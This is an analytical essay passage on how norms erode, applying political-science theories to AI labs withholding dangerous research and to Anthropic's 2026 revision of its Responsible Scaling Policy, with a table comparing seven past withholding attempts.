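Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in a 2012 article that a norm starts to erode when someone breaks it and nobody punishes them (summarised in Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, *Things We Lost in the Fire*, 2013). Others then break it too, and the norm is gone once people stop regarding the new behaviour as a violation. One of their cases is unrestricted submarine warfare. A 1936 protocol required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it, but Germany, Britain and the United States all sank merchant ships without warning in the Second World War. At Nuremberg, the judges convicted the German admiral Karl Dönitz of other crimes but did not base his sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules, partly because the Allies had done the same.

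If an AI lab published a practical attack on a widely used cipher and kept its customers, staff and government contracts, other labs would similarly learn that breaking the norm carries little penalty, and they might break it openly too. In a follow-up paper, *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) found that challengers violate a norm when it is not embedded in a system of international negotiations. AI labs have no forum for renegotiating a withholding norm, so a dissatisfied lab would probably just publish.

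But a norm can survive being broken. *Why norms rarely die* disputes that the norm died in the submarine case and several others, arguing that compliance rises and falls, interpretations shift, and governments add exceptions without abandoning a norm. If one lab broke a withholding norm with a single publication, that would therefore be weak evidence that the norm was decaying, and the other labs' reactions would be more informative.

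In *Norm regress*, Ryder McKeown argues that members of the Bush administration deliberately weakened the norm against torture after the attacks of September 2001, although the United States had been its most important supporter. He thought that a public challenge weakens a norm somewhat even if its defenders win the argument. The damage in this case was limited. Americans became more willing to support torture, but American policy does not seem to have changed global human rights trends, and President Obama renounced torture in one of his first official acts.

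A new norm can also weaken because supporters of the old one never gave up. Alan Bloomfield studied such defenders of the status quo in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*. His idea is better at explaining why new norms stall than why established ones decline. Applying it also requires knowing which norm is established. Among academics that is openness, but the leading American labs now keep model weights private, so someone there who wanted to publish them would be challenging the status quo.

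All three accounts treat opposition as bad for a norm, but Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think its effect depends on what people are arguing about. Nobody can foresee every situation when writing a rule, so people have to argue about when it applies and what it requires, and this usually makes the rule clearer. A norm is in danger when people start to question whether anyone should follow it, especially if the argument never stops.

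Deitelhoff and Zimmermann discuss two cases, the "responsibility to protect", which came up when a cyclone struck Myanmar, and the ban on commercial whaling. Governments argued mainly about when the responsibility applied, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think this strengthened it. The whaling dispute began the same way but turned into an argument about whether the ban was justified, which weakened the ban. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

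By this standard, AI labs could disagree about whether an attack on a cipher is practical enough to withhold without weakening the norm. The norm would be at greater risk if they began to argue that secrecy mainly helps the NSA or the companies already ahead. In practice, the two kinds of argument can be hard to tell apart, because someone who rejects a norm can keep finding reasons why it does not apply.

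Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues later examined why disputes move from one question to the other in *International Norm Disputes* (2023). In their contemporary cases, challengers turned against a norm because they thought international institutions treated them unfairly, while in the historical cases the challengers' relative power mattered. Chinese AI labs could object that rules they had no part in writing are unfair, and they have enough power for the objection to matter.

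### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing the training and release of its models if it could not make them safe enough. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the industry's threshold-based safety policies and a model for many of the others. The policy set capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and required certain safeguards to be ready before a model reached each one.

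Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception, which at first let the company loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version of the Responsible Scaling Policy broadened the exception to cover a competitor reaching a dangerous level without equivalent protections. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards and turned many of the stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

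The company's main reason was the holdout problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the model of nine labs, a lab that holds back alone delays a dangerous publication only slightly, which supports part of this argument.

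A lab might still hold back alone to persuade others. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have led to wider action. Anthropic (2026) replied that the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade anyone. In May 2025 it had strengthened its protections because it could no longer show that its models were of little help to someone making a biological weapon. But it could not show from its tests that the danger was high either, and long laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and noted that the think tank RAND considered the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

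Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, also objected that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite conclusion would have required a pause (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but his account suggests that a strict withholding rule can discourage a lab from looking for the dangers that would trigger it.

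Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the timing to a Pentagon pressure campaign. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year.

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to the broken promise. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that people had relied on the commitment and that breaking it would make future coordination between labs and governments harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise. Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

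Williams and Freund came to see the change as better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not honour, but they feared other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Chris Painter of METR warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises so gradually that nobody reacts.

McKeown's theory fits this case best, because Anthropic had done the most to promote such commitments and then weakened them. Panke and Petersohn's fits less well, since Anthropic changed the rule before openly breaking it. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, the dispute was partly about application, because nobody could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. But Anthropic also disputed the commitment's validity by rejecting the idea that one company should have to pause alone.

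Anthropic did keep a narrower commitment to delay a highly capable model under either of two conditions. The first is that it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The second is that all its competitors with such models can make that argument and it cannot yet match their safety. The second condition resembles a pledge that takes effect only when every capable lab has signed. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether either condition applies.

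Nine months later, the company held back anyway. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive's announcement that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the weights. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. A lab can evidently show restraint after giving up a formal commitment to it, much as UN peacekeeping changed without the norm changing.

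Criticism may have contributed to Anthropic's six-week delay in releasing its next model. On 18 November, a statement in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) had accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, and more than 1,000 people had signed it within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), so investors did not seem to think the delay would cost the company much. Zvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and it is debatable whether six weeks qualifies.

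### Gradual loosening

Norms can also erode without anyone deciding to abandon them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* applies to AI an idea that came from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. By the night before the disaster, the burden of proof was on the people who wanted a delay, when it should have been on those who wanted to launch.

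The February decision does not fit this pattern, because Anthropic announced it and explained it at length. The company's earlier revisions, listed in the changelog of the same policy, fit somewhat better. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full safety assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next level of danger in advance. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger protections, it decided that those protections did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights.

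Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons were good. For example, it found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. During the same period, it also added new thresholds and built better filters against misuse. The changelog shows some loosening, but it does not show that Anthropic had become careless because it had been lucky so far. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* does not settle this either, because it argues by analogy from three disasters and has no new data on AI labs.

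### Seven attempts compared

Theories of norm death mostly concern norms that were once strong, but few attempts to withhold research have produced a strong norm. The table compares seven of these attempts on eight conditions that could help such a norm last. "Planned" means that the organisers proposed something but never got to use it. The row on AI findings refers to practical attacks on ciphers in use. The ratings are judgements, and a few could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

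| Case and outcome | All capable actors included | Breach visible | Rule clear | Lawful channel for restricted sharing | Credit preserved | No strong rival norm | Promoter trusted | Review early enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939: failed | No | Yes | Partly | Planned | Planned | No | No | No |
| Fission, 1940: held | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in wartime | Yes | Yes |
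| H5N1 redaction: failed | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cryptography, 1980s: faded | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Software flaws: held, now under strain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| AI findings, 2026: holding so far | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| AI weights: split between two norms | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

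The two successful norms, on fission in 1940 and on software flaws, each had a clear rule, a working channel for sharing, credit for the finder and review before publication. None of the three attempts that failed or faded fully met any of these conditions. Researchers following the successful norms could also expect to publish eventually, an assurance that the H5N1 researchers and the authors who deferred to the NSA lacked.

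The failed plan of 1939 also provided for credit and restricted sharing. These provisions make a withholding norm easier to follow, but they were not enough, and it probably took the war to make physicists accept one.

Software disclosure norms can hold without including everyone because a single holdout does limited damage. With AI findings and weights, as with fission research, a single holdout could do more. The greatest weakness of the norm against publishing attacks on ciphers is probably that it doesn't include everyone either, even though a single breach could do far more damage than in software disclosure.

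Trust also mattered less in software than elsewhere, because Google could enforce its deadlines on vendors who resented them. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot put comparable pressure on a rival lab that wants to publish.

In almost every case, whether the norm succeeded or failed, researchers could see when someone broke it, so visibility does not explain the difference. It may still be necessary for success. In cryptography, the one exception, readers of a paper could not tell whether its author had sent it to the NSA first. Colleagues therefore could not disapprove of authors who hadn't, and the scheme faded without anyone having to attack it.

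The comparison has serious limits. It covers eight conditions but only seven cases, two of them still undecided, so nobody can work out how much each condition contributes. The cases are also not independent, because AI labs borrowed their practices from software security. And once an attempt has failed, it is easier to see that its rule was unclear or that people distrusted its promoter.

These seven cases are also well known because someone argued about them in public or wrote them up afterwards, and successful secrecy leaves much less evidence. If academics had not rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, one of the more effective examples of withholding might still be unknown. Scientists may have kept other results secret permanently, so the table could make withholding look less successful than it has been.

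But some failures go unrecorded too. A researcher who suggested restraint to a few colleagues and got no reply would leave as little trace as one who kept a secret for life. The cases can therefore show how withholding norms hold or fail, but not how often.
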